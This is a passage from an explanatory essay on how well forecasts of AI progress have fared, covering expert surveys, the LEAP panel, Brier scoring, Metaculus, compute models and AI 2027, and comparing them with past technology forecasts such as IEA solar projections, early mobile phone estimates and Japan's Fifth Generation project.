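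There are also reasons to doubt that AI researchers are good at answering this kind of question. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. People tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, and the 2047 date, which was 24 years away at the time of the survey, falls within that range.

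The change between surveys is more informative than either date because both surveys used the same wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

### A panel that answers every month

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in forecasting in the 1980s, when he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). He is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI plans to run LEAP for three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers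 and people from industry. About 60 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words in all to explain their answers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

FRI tries to define its terms precisely. For a survey in April and May 2026, it defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of each job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and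 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, if that happened, the median expected year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Other forecasters get much earlier dates for easier targets. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Both that date and LEAP's 2050 could be right, because a system that does AI research well might be poor at other professions. They would be harder to reconcile if AI researchers then used that system to improve AI much faster.

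Even careful question writers make mistakes. In its first survey, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of that year. An answer of 25% for rapid progress could mean that the panellist sees a one-in-four chance that everybody will choose it, or that she is certain a quarter of the panel will. Critics pointed out that FRI had presented such answers in a misleading way, and FRI revised its report. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) also objects that even the slowest scenario was close to AGI, so panellists who expected less progress had no scenario that matched their view.

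### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 20% chance each, about 20 of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

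The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the days apart. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a completely confident wrong one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change over four months. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95,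 and the experts (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. If AI had not reached that level, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007.

The formula also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 30% likely and reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she reports zero to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.30.

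We need many questions to judge whether forecasters are biased, because even a calibrated forecaster will sometimes score badly on one. If such a forecaster gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 events, about one of them should happen on average.

### How benchmark forecasts turned out

In 2021, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted AI's scores over the next four years on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, according to *AI's bewildering rate of change*. The actual score was 50.3%, close to the 52% they expected for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, they expected 57% and the best model got 68%.

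The forecasters had also been too sure of themselves. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could enter, but one of them, in a comment on *AI Forecasting One Year In*, a review of the contest, thought 50.3% would very likely have been outside his range even without the limit. The limit may explain part of the miss on MMLU.

The forecast for MATH was too low because of a single model, Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3% and came out in the last days of June 2022. A week earlier, the best published score was about 7%, and the forecast would have looked slightly too high. Forecasters who follow a trend can't predict which week a new method will arrive, but they can allow for one by giving high scores more probability.

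Forecasters in the same contest overestimated how quickly AI would improve at recognizing images that somebody had altered slightly to fool the system.

The 2022 tournament had the same problem with AI on a larger scale. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
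| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and that affected all four. The forecasts in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The experts' mistake was smaller than the superforecasters'. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have given the whole set a one-in-500 chance, and the superforecasters' would have given it one in 32,000.

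On the 38 questions that FRI could score by 2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. Even the medians didn't beat continuing the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Participants overestimated green technology, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so their error on AI didn't come from general pessimism about technology.

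LEAP's experts have underestimated AI too. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

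That seems right, but this test is weak evidence. GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. A reader pointed out that the previous top four models had each solved only one problem, but three different ones between them. The best single score therefore understated what AI could already do, and GPT-5.2 added two problems to the total.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts also look too low. In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, so AI was already close to both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

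The panel also forecast when AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon, and the median expert gave a 50% chance of 2030 or earlier. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, METR's rate for models since 2023, it would reach eight hours around November 2026. The experts' forecast therefore implies that the trend will slow sharply. Superforecasters, who had been further off than the experts in 2022, were closer to the trend this time, with a median of 2028.

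Officials can't tell from this evidence whose long-run forecasts to believe. FRI found no significant link between people's accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

### Metaculus dates that moved later

On Metaculus, anyone can forecast at any time, and the site combines the forecasts into a community prediction. This prediction can change within days of a new model's release, while a survey may take a year to appear. Each question has written rules for deciding the outcome. The main question on AGI requires a single system to pass a demanding conversation test, answer expert-level questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. Someone who expected AI to do office work by 2028 but struggle with physical assembly could therefore forecast a much later date for this question.

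The median date for that question fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. It had been 2031 in December 2024, but forecasters moved it two years later during 2025. By July 2026 it had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032. The expected wait stayed at around seven years over 2025, as would happen if forecasters kept their general impression of how far away something is and forgot that a year had passed. Other forecasters moved their dates later in the same period for specific reasons, such as disappointment with how AI agents performed.

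The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2023 that earlier Metaculus forecasts had also tended to predict faster AI progress than occurred. Adjusting every forecast towards faster progress, based only on MATH and the Olympiad, would have made some of those older forecasts worse.

A good record on short-term questions takes years to build. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had a clear answer by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Sarma and colleagues consider Metaculus well calibrated on its resolved questions, but they warn that this doesn't show its AGI forecasts are right, because AGI is a one-time event that hasn't happened.

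AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters at short-term questions. In September 2026 an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier, but this time their lead was far too small to be statistically significant.

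FRI's comparison, ForecastBench, uses a version of the Brier score on which guessing 50% every time earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. When Harford wrote his column, superforecasters had 68.9 points and the best AI system had 68.8. The wider lesson may be that neither does much better on hard questions than guessing 50% every time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a reason to look for gaps in the benchmark, but the shortage of long-term results matters to anyone who wants a forecast of AI in 2035.

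### Compute models and AI 2027

Compute-based models calculate a date from guesses about the factors that determine it, rather than relying on a direct guess. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, then projected when somebody could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050. Analysts who have since put newer trends into such models get around 2030.

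The brain is a very loose guide to how much compute AI will need. Common estimates of how many operations a second would match it range from 10^13 to 10^17, a factor of 10,000. If the training compute needed rises in proportion, and the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, moving from the low estimate to the high one takes 5.7 years. Spending can't grow that fast forever, and if compute grew by only 50% a year, the same increase would take almost 23 years. The model gives a precise-looking probability for each year, even though one uncertain number can shift its forecast by decades.

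The method is good at showing where people disagree. If two analysts get 2030 and 2050 from the same model, they can compare their inputs and see, for example, that one expects investment to run out. A survey respondent who writes only "2050" does not reveal the assumptions behind that date.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses a model of this type, which draws on METR's time horizons, to predict when AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. The group is better known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, a company has AI programmers better than any human by March 2027, uses them to speed up its research, and has vastly superhuman AI by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was the lead author.

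Few scenario writers check their own work, but in early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its descriptions of what AI would be like and how companies would use it were on track. At that pace, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028, 35 months after April 2025 instead of 23.

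People who grade their own forecasts have some freedom in how they weigh the results, and descriptive predictions are easier to mark as correct than numerical ones. Still, the predictions in *AI 2027* were specific enough to be proven wrong, and the group reported that progress was slower than in its story. LEAP's experts predicted too little progress on the programming tests at about the same time as *AI 2027* predicted too much.

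Kokotajlo moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. By August 2026 the group's forecasts were getting slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### Reports by international panels

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first global summit on AI safety, held in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs the group of about 100 experts who write it, and some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate advisers. The report reviews published research on what AI can do, what harm it could cause and how to reduce that harm. It describes where the experts disagree, and it doesn't give a date for AGI.

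Governments can use a text like this as common ground in negotiations because officials from rival countries have helped review it. But such a text takes months to write. The writers finished the first full edition in early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of reasoning. Bengio had to add a note about o3 before publication in January 2025. Two updates followed in October and November 2025, and a second edition in February 2026.

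The UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary report, which is meant to inform policy but not recommend it. The panel can inform countries that have no testing institute of their own. It also depends on published evidence, so it faces the same delay, and its members can't examine companies' internal work unless the companies let them.

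### RAND's advice to plan with scenarios

Sarma and colleagues reviewed most of these methods for RAND in early 2026. Language models drafted most of their text, which the researchers then checked and revised. They rated how robust the different signals are, by which they mean how consistent and independent, and not how accurately they predict a date:

| Signal | RAND's rating |
| --- | --- |
| Growth in computing power | High |
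| Capital investment | High |
| Forecasts moving earlier across several methods | High |
| Performance continuing to improve predictably with scale | Medium |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low |

The third rating seems too high, because Metaculus users read the surveys, survey respondents read about the compute models, and many of the people who build those models know one another. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that such communities can make correlated errors. If one widely read analysis persuades everyone, forecasts from all three methods will shift together, and the evidence will be no stronger than before.

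They mainly advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios and to stop planning around a particular year. They compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want planners to choose plausible scenarios that would have large consequences and need preparation, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them change course.

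LEAP's figures show why a single year is a poor basis for a plan. Suppose a government would need ten years to rebuild its training system for a labour market with AGI. If it planned around the experts' median of 2050, it would start in 2040. But the experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive this century and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Together, these imply about a 20% chance that AGI would arrive before the government started. Considering a scenario in which AGI arrives in the late 2030s would have exposed this problem.

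The experience with *AI 2027* also supports the advice. A company that had used the scenario to think about how AI agents would affect its software teams would have prepared for roughly the right things, but dismissing its programmers in time for March 2027 would have been too early.

But planners still need some estimate of probability. Suppose preparing for a scenario costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the scenario came true. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%. A scenario described only as "plausible" might have a 20% chance, which would justify the spending, or a 2% chance, in which case the government should spend the money on something else. Defence planners can ignore this problem more easily than most, because they have large budgets and already have forces that they can use in several kinds of war.

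Scenario planning without agreed probabilities can also let each organisation plan for the future that suits its budget. During the missile gap debate, American agencies had to choose between three hypothetical Soviet programmes, and the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, chose the largest. AI companies and their critics could just as easily choose scenarios that suit them.

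Combining scenarios with scored forecasts would work better. Scenarios would help officials work out what they might need, and short-term forecasts, such as what time horizon models will reach in a year, would show which scenario was becoming more likely. The forecasters would also build a public track record. Panels have often failed to beat a simple trend on AI, so officials should ask for the trend's prediction alongside the panel's and have the panel explain any large difference.

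Making scenarios also has some value regardless of the forecasts it produces. Harford argues that it brings experts and decision-makers together to think through the unexpected, and that someone who only asks a computer for a probability misses this. He cites research by Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because a minister told that an event is 20% likely doesn't learn whether any decision would change that. A more useful question is how the event's date would change if governments restricted chip exports. AI systems could answer thousands of such questions cheaply, but when FRI tested them in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*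 in late 2026 thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional questions are also harder to score, because if governments don't restrict exports, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had.

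## Projections of other technologies that went wrong

Nobody can check long-range forecasts of AI against results yet, but forecasters have been projecting solar power for decades. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes projections every year, and it projected far too little solar power. It made this error without the access problems of the analysts who imagined a missile gap, since solar power was never a secret technology and the IEA gets official statistics from its member countries.

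### Solar power

The IEA's best-known projections appear in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The table compares three of them with what happened, in gigawatts (GW) of new solar capacity a year:

| When published | Projection in the main scenarios | What the world installed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around the start of 2016 | About 50 GW a year, with growth levelling off from 2017 | About 75 GW in 2016 and 100 GW in 2017 |
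| November 2018 | A decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | Over 400 GW in 2023 and over 550 GW in 2024 |
| Late 2025 | An average of 540 to 650 GW a year until 2035 | Too early to tell |

In 2018 the IEA projected how much solar capacity the world would be installing in 2035. By 2024 the world was already installing six times that much. Pulse Ghana, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* report the IEA's projections.

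In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes how the IEA repeated the error. Each year it raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay at about that level, even though they had kept growing.

The choice of curve makes little difference at first and a very large one later. Imagine that a country installs 100, 125 and 155 units of some technology in three successive years. A straight line that rises by 27.5 units a year passes within 2% of all three points. So does an exponential curve that rises by 24.5% a year. Nobody could choose between them by looking at how well they fit, but they soon diverge:

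| Years after the last point | Installations stay flat | Straight line | Exponential curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 155 | 182 | 193 |
| 5 | 155 | 292 | 464 |
| 10 | 155 | 429 | 1,389 |

After one year, the linear and exponential projections differ by 6%, which a forecaster could easily attribute to a good year. After ten years, the exponential projection is more than three times the linear one and nine times the flat one. An agency that checks only its one-year forecasts would therefore learn too late that it had chosen the wrong projection.

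Forecasters also greatly underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from the large computer models that economists use to study climate policy. On average, the projections had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had them falling by as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it cost $20 at the actual rate.

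Some projections were wrong because modellers had set a minimum cost for solar power or a maximum speed at which it could grow, and the real figures went past those limits. Professional caution may also have contributed. Ajay Gambhir, a researcher quoted by Quartz, said experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that something will become 80% cheaper in ten years, as solar power had just done.

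### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a rule for how the cost of aeroplanes fell as factories made more of them. It has since turned out to describe many other products. Each time total production to date doubles, the cost of a unit falls by about the same percentage:

cost = a × x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first one, and b sets how fast costs fall. The cost of solar panels has fallen about 20% with each doubling of x, so b is about 0.32.

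World solar capacity grew from about 40 GW at the end of 2010 to about 750 GW ten years later, or 4.2 doublings. If costs fell 20% with each doubling, they should have fallen by about 61%. That is less than the actual 80% but far closer to it than the 23% in the average model.

To use Wright's law, though, a forecaster has to know how much people will build. If solar installations had stayed at the 2010 level of about 17 GW a year, cumulative capacity would have doubled only 2.4 times, and the same formula would have given a cost reduction of 41%. So an agency that wrongly expects flat installations will also underestimate how fast costs will fall, and its cost forecast will then seem to confirm that few people will buy more panels.

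Economists disagree about how much of the fall in costs is due to production. When production grows exponentially, costs that fall by a fixed percentage with every doubling of production (Wright's law) also fall by a steady percentage every year, so a simple trend over time (a version of Moore's law) fits the data about equally well. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested both rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better. If production drives costs down, a government can speed up the fall by buying early, but if time alone does, it should wait until the technology is cheap.

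### The IEA's reply

The IEA's main scenarios show where the energy system would go under policies that governments have already adopted or announced, so that ministers can see what those policies would achieve. The IEA says these scenarios are not forecasts. If China or Germany then strengthens its support for solar power, the projection will be too low, but the IEA will not have made a mistake. Many governments did strengthen their support in these years.

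That reply explains only part of the error. The Outlooks' projections of total energy demand used the same policy assumption, but a study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found those projections largely accurate. The underestimates were mostly in renewable power, especially solar.

The IEA also publishes explicit five-year forecasts, and those were too low as well. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* compared the agency's successive forecasts of how much capacity the world would add over the same five years. The forecast for all renewables rose from about 1,090 GW in the 2020 report to 1,496 GW in 2021 and about 1,920 GW in 2022. Some of the last increase was a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which energy analysts could not have been expected to foresee.

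Commercial forecasters, who have no reason to hold policy fixed, also underestimated solar installations. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to reach at most 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but PV Tech reported that the industry had installed about 135 GW in a single year. BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts were closer, averaging about 10% below actual installations since 2011, according to a separate pv magazine article. However, they cover a much shorter period than the IEA's scenarios.

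A minister could have safely used the IEA's figures as a lower bound. Many readers instead took them as the most likely outcome, which was predictable because the agency puts them at the centre of its main report.

The IEA's latest projections are again roughly flat. In October 2025 it expected almost 600 GW of new solar power that year and slightly less each year from 2026 to 2028, partly because of slowdowns in China and the United States, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). This forecast may be right, because China had just stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar plants and no market grows exponentially forever. Rejecting it only because similar forecasts failed would repeat the IEA's mistake of mechanically extrapolating from the past.

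### An exponential that wasn't there

Wrongly assuming exponential growth can be just as costly. In 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that Internet traffic "doubles every 100 days", which would mean growth of more than 1,000% a year. The claim also circulated among analysts and journalists. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks based on such claims, according to a news story reposted by Neowin, creating a glut of optical fibre.

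Internet traffic may have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996. For the rest of the decade it doubled every 12 to 18 months, according to CAIDA, a research group that measures the Internet. Over six years, doubling every 90 days multiplies traffic by about 16 million, while doubling every 12 to 18 months multiplies it by 16 to 64. CAIDA calculated that the higher figure would have required hundreds of millions of people to use fast connections around the clock, at a time when most of them had slow modems and went online for about an hour a day.

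This failure was partly due to a lack of access to data. The public network that had supplied traffic data closed in 1995, and the private companies that took over would not release theirs. Telecom investors had almost no data and believed a number that everyone else was repeating. The true growth rate took about five years to come out. The IEA, by contrast, had good data but assumed too little growth.

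### How error grows with distance

A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by following the trend and giving a range for how wrong it might be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how wide that range should be. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by the same amount each year on average, with a random shock added every year. The shocks accumulate, so the cost doesn't return to its old trend line after one.

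Such a forecast has two sources of error. One is the shocks that have yet to happen. The other is that the forecaster has estimated the trend from a limited number of past years and may have the slope slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year the trend is extended. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope of the trend.

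If a technology's cost has fallen by 10% a year for ten years, with yearly shocks of about 15%, the typical error in projecting that trend is 17% after one year, a factor of about two after ten and a factor of 3.2 after 20. If the technology costs $100 today, the trend puts it at $35 in ten years, and the true cost should be between $18 and $68 about two thirds of the time. Despite that wide range, a government could conclude that a large fall was very likely.

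The formula also shows why a long record helps. The team in the hacking example had only two measurements, so m was one. In a forecast ten steps ahead, uncertainty about the slope would contribute ten times as much to the squared error as all the future shocks combined.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then, and comparing them with what followed. Once they allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, the errors grew about as the model predicted. Way and colleagues used a similar method for their energy forecasts.

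The method can't predict the next shock. When the price of polysilicon, the main raw material for solar panels, collapsed after the pandemic, solar prices plunged. A review of 40 studies and 150 scenarios found that none had foreseen it, pv magazine reported. Unlike a single projected line, a range at least leaves room for such events.

### 900,000 mobile phones

The most quoted bad forecast in business is probably that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000, when the actual number was 109 million. In the usual story, the consultancy McKinsey gave AT&T this forecast in 1980, and AT&T lost interest in mobile phones as a result.

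Nobody seems to have published the original study, and the retellings differ. *The Cell-Phone Revolution*, an American Heritage article from around 2007, gives the usual version. *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company history hosted by WINLAB, doesn't mention McKinsey. It traces the figure to projections that AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, and that the cable television entrepreneur Craig McCaw found there in 1981. Both accounts could be true, since AT&T might have given the regulator its consultants' number. Later versions are less careful. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, treats the 900,000 as a worldwide forecast, as The Economist had in 1999, and uses "smart phones" in its title although the forecast was for cell phones.

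It is also doubtful that the forecast alone drove AT&T out of the mobile business. The government was breaking up the company, and AT&T's mobile licences went to the regional telephone companies that split from it in January 1984. The FCC allowed two mobile carriers in each market and reserved one place for the local telephone company, a role AT&T lost in the split. A higher forecast might have made AT&T fight harder, but the company was not free to keep everything.

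McCaw saw the same bad forecast as a reason to buy mobile licences. His company had revenue of only $5 million a year, so a market of 900,000 subscribers looked large to him. He used AT&T's data to persuade banks that the licences were worth more than the going price of $4.50 per person living in the area. In 1989 his company paid $350 a person to take over a rival. AT&T, which had lost money because of the forecast, bought McCaw's business in 1994 for about $12 billion.

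AT&T's forecast was not unusual for its time. Time magazine reported that Motorola, which had built the first hand-held mobile phone, projected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets by 2000. The magazine compared that figure with the number of phones in the whole country, which exaggerates the error. If those ten markets had about a quarter of the country's phones, Motorola's projection was too low by a factor of about 130, close to the factor of 120 in the AT&T story.

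Both forecasts probably went wrong on price. In 1984 a car phone cost about $2,500 and the only portable one cost more than $4,000, so forecasters were estimating demand for a very expensive product. But some people at the time expected prices to fall. Leinster (1984), in *Mobile phones*, an article for Fortune, wrote that there would be nearly a million subscribers by 1990 even on the "unlikely assumption" that costs stayed where they were. The actual number was 3.5 million, and American Heritage lists Leinster's figure among the failed forecasts. Leinster had offered it as a low case, but American Heritage left out the condition, much as readers did with the IEA's scenarios.

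The country passed a million subscribers less than four years after the first commercial service opened in October 1983, according to RCR Wireless. Forecasters then raised their numbers, but not by enough. In 1990 the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette expected 56 to 67 million users by 2000, which was too low by a factor of less than two. Seven years of sales data had made the forecast much better, even allowing for the shorter period it covered. An error of 120 times over 20 years is the same as underestimating growth by 27% every year, while the bank's error was about 6% a year.

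AT&T was far too optimistic about the Picturephone, a video telephone it launched in 1970. It expected a million to be in use by 1980 but found only a few hundred customers. Its engineers were right that both products could work, but its forecasts of how many people would pay for them were wrong in opposite directions.

### The American list of 1937

In 1937 a US government committee published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, one of the first official attempts to survey coming inventions across the whole economy. The sociologist William Ogburn led the work. The committee thought forecasting was feasible because inventions spread slowly. S. Colum Gilfillan, who contributed to the report, studied 19 important inventions and found that they took an average of 50 years to go from a first working model or patent to important use. At that pace, the inventions that would change the 1950s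 would already exist, and officials would only have to identify them.

The committee picked out 13. A rough scoring with hindsight looks like this:

| Result | Inventions on the list |
| --- | --- |
| Became important | Mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, photoelectric cell, synthetic rubber, artificial fibres from cellulose, television, fax |
| Found a smaller market than many had hoped | Prefabricated houses, car trailers |
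| Stayed marginal in the United States | Petrol from coal, aircraft that take off steeply, growing crops in trays |

Eight clear successes out of 13 is a good result, and the cotton picker was an especially useful choice. The committee saw that the machine could put large numbers of farm workers in the South out of work. Cotton pickers spread after the Second World War, and millions of people left the rural South for cities in the following decades, partly because of the machines.

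The committee is better known for omitting nuclear energy, radar, jet engines, antibiotics and computers, all of which were changing the world within about ten years. It could not have caught them all by trying harder. Scientists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, so in 1937 there was nothing to monitor. Radar existed, but armed forces were developing it in secret. Penicillin had been in the scientific literature since 1929 and the jet engine had been patented in 1930, so a wider search of public sources might have found both.

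War then shortened the delays on which the method relied. Governments took penicillin from a laboratory curiosity to mass production in a few years because wounded soldiers needed it. An average of 50 years is a poor guide to how long an invention will take when a government urgently wants it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer to an international conference in Tokyo. The machines would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, and would understand speech and translate between languages. Officials called them the fifth generation, counting computers based on vacuum tubes, transistors and two stages of integrated circuits as the first four.

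Western governments and companies took the plan as a warning that Japan would soon dominate computing. They had some reason to, since Japan had run a successful government research programme on chips in the late 1970s and its companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the United States could lose its lead in computing as well.

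Governments responded within two years:

| Programme | Size | What it aimed at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US Defense Department | About $1 billion, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence for military uses, such as a vehicle that drives itself |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, United States | Funded by a group of American companies | Shared long-term research |
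| Alvey programme, Britain | £350 million, from government and industry | Joint research by companies and universities |

The Japanese project spent about $400 million and ended in 1992. Its researchers built working parallel computers that met some of their targets for reasoning speed, but the machines did not understand language as people had hoped, and hardly anyone wanted to buy them. The team had chosen specialised hardware and an unusual style of programming. Meanwhile, ordinary processors became faster and cheaper so quickly that most special-purpose AI machines could not compete. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone who wanted it.

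The alarm was false. The project failed mainly because of its own technical choices, and it would probably have failed even without the Western response.

Western observers could easily learn about the project, because the Japanese published their plan and welcomed foreign visitors, but they mistook a list of research goals for a schedule. Japan's success in memory chips was weak evidence that the project would succeed, since making a known product more cheaply and reliably is a different task from inventing machines that reason.

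The response to the false alarm had some benefits. According to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, the Defense Department programme did not deliver the vehicle it had promised, but it paid for useful work on parallel computing and speech recognition. Official evaluators of Alvey found in 1991 that it had got companies and universities to work together but had not made the British industry more competitive. A government that responds to an uncertain warning by funding research will at least get some research, whereas the companies that believed the claims about Internet traffic were left with cables nobody needed.

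### Scoring whole lists of old forecasts

Famous cases like these can't show how often forecasters are wrong. Studies that score a complete list of old forecasts give a better estimate.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a small panel of experts judge all 100 for a study published in 2002, and they found that fewer than half had arrived on time. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 75%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

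About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Kahn and Wiener correctly expected widespread business use of computers and even mentioned two-way pocket phones, but they also wrongly expected artificial moons to light large areas at night. Albright linked the success in computing to its long, steady fall in costs, which let forecasters estimate what would become affordable. That explanation is plausible, though the cost of solar power also fell steadily and most forecasters failed to use that trend.

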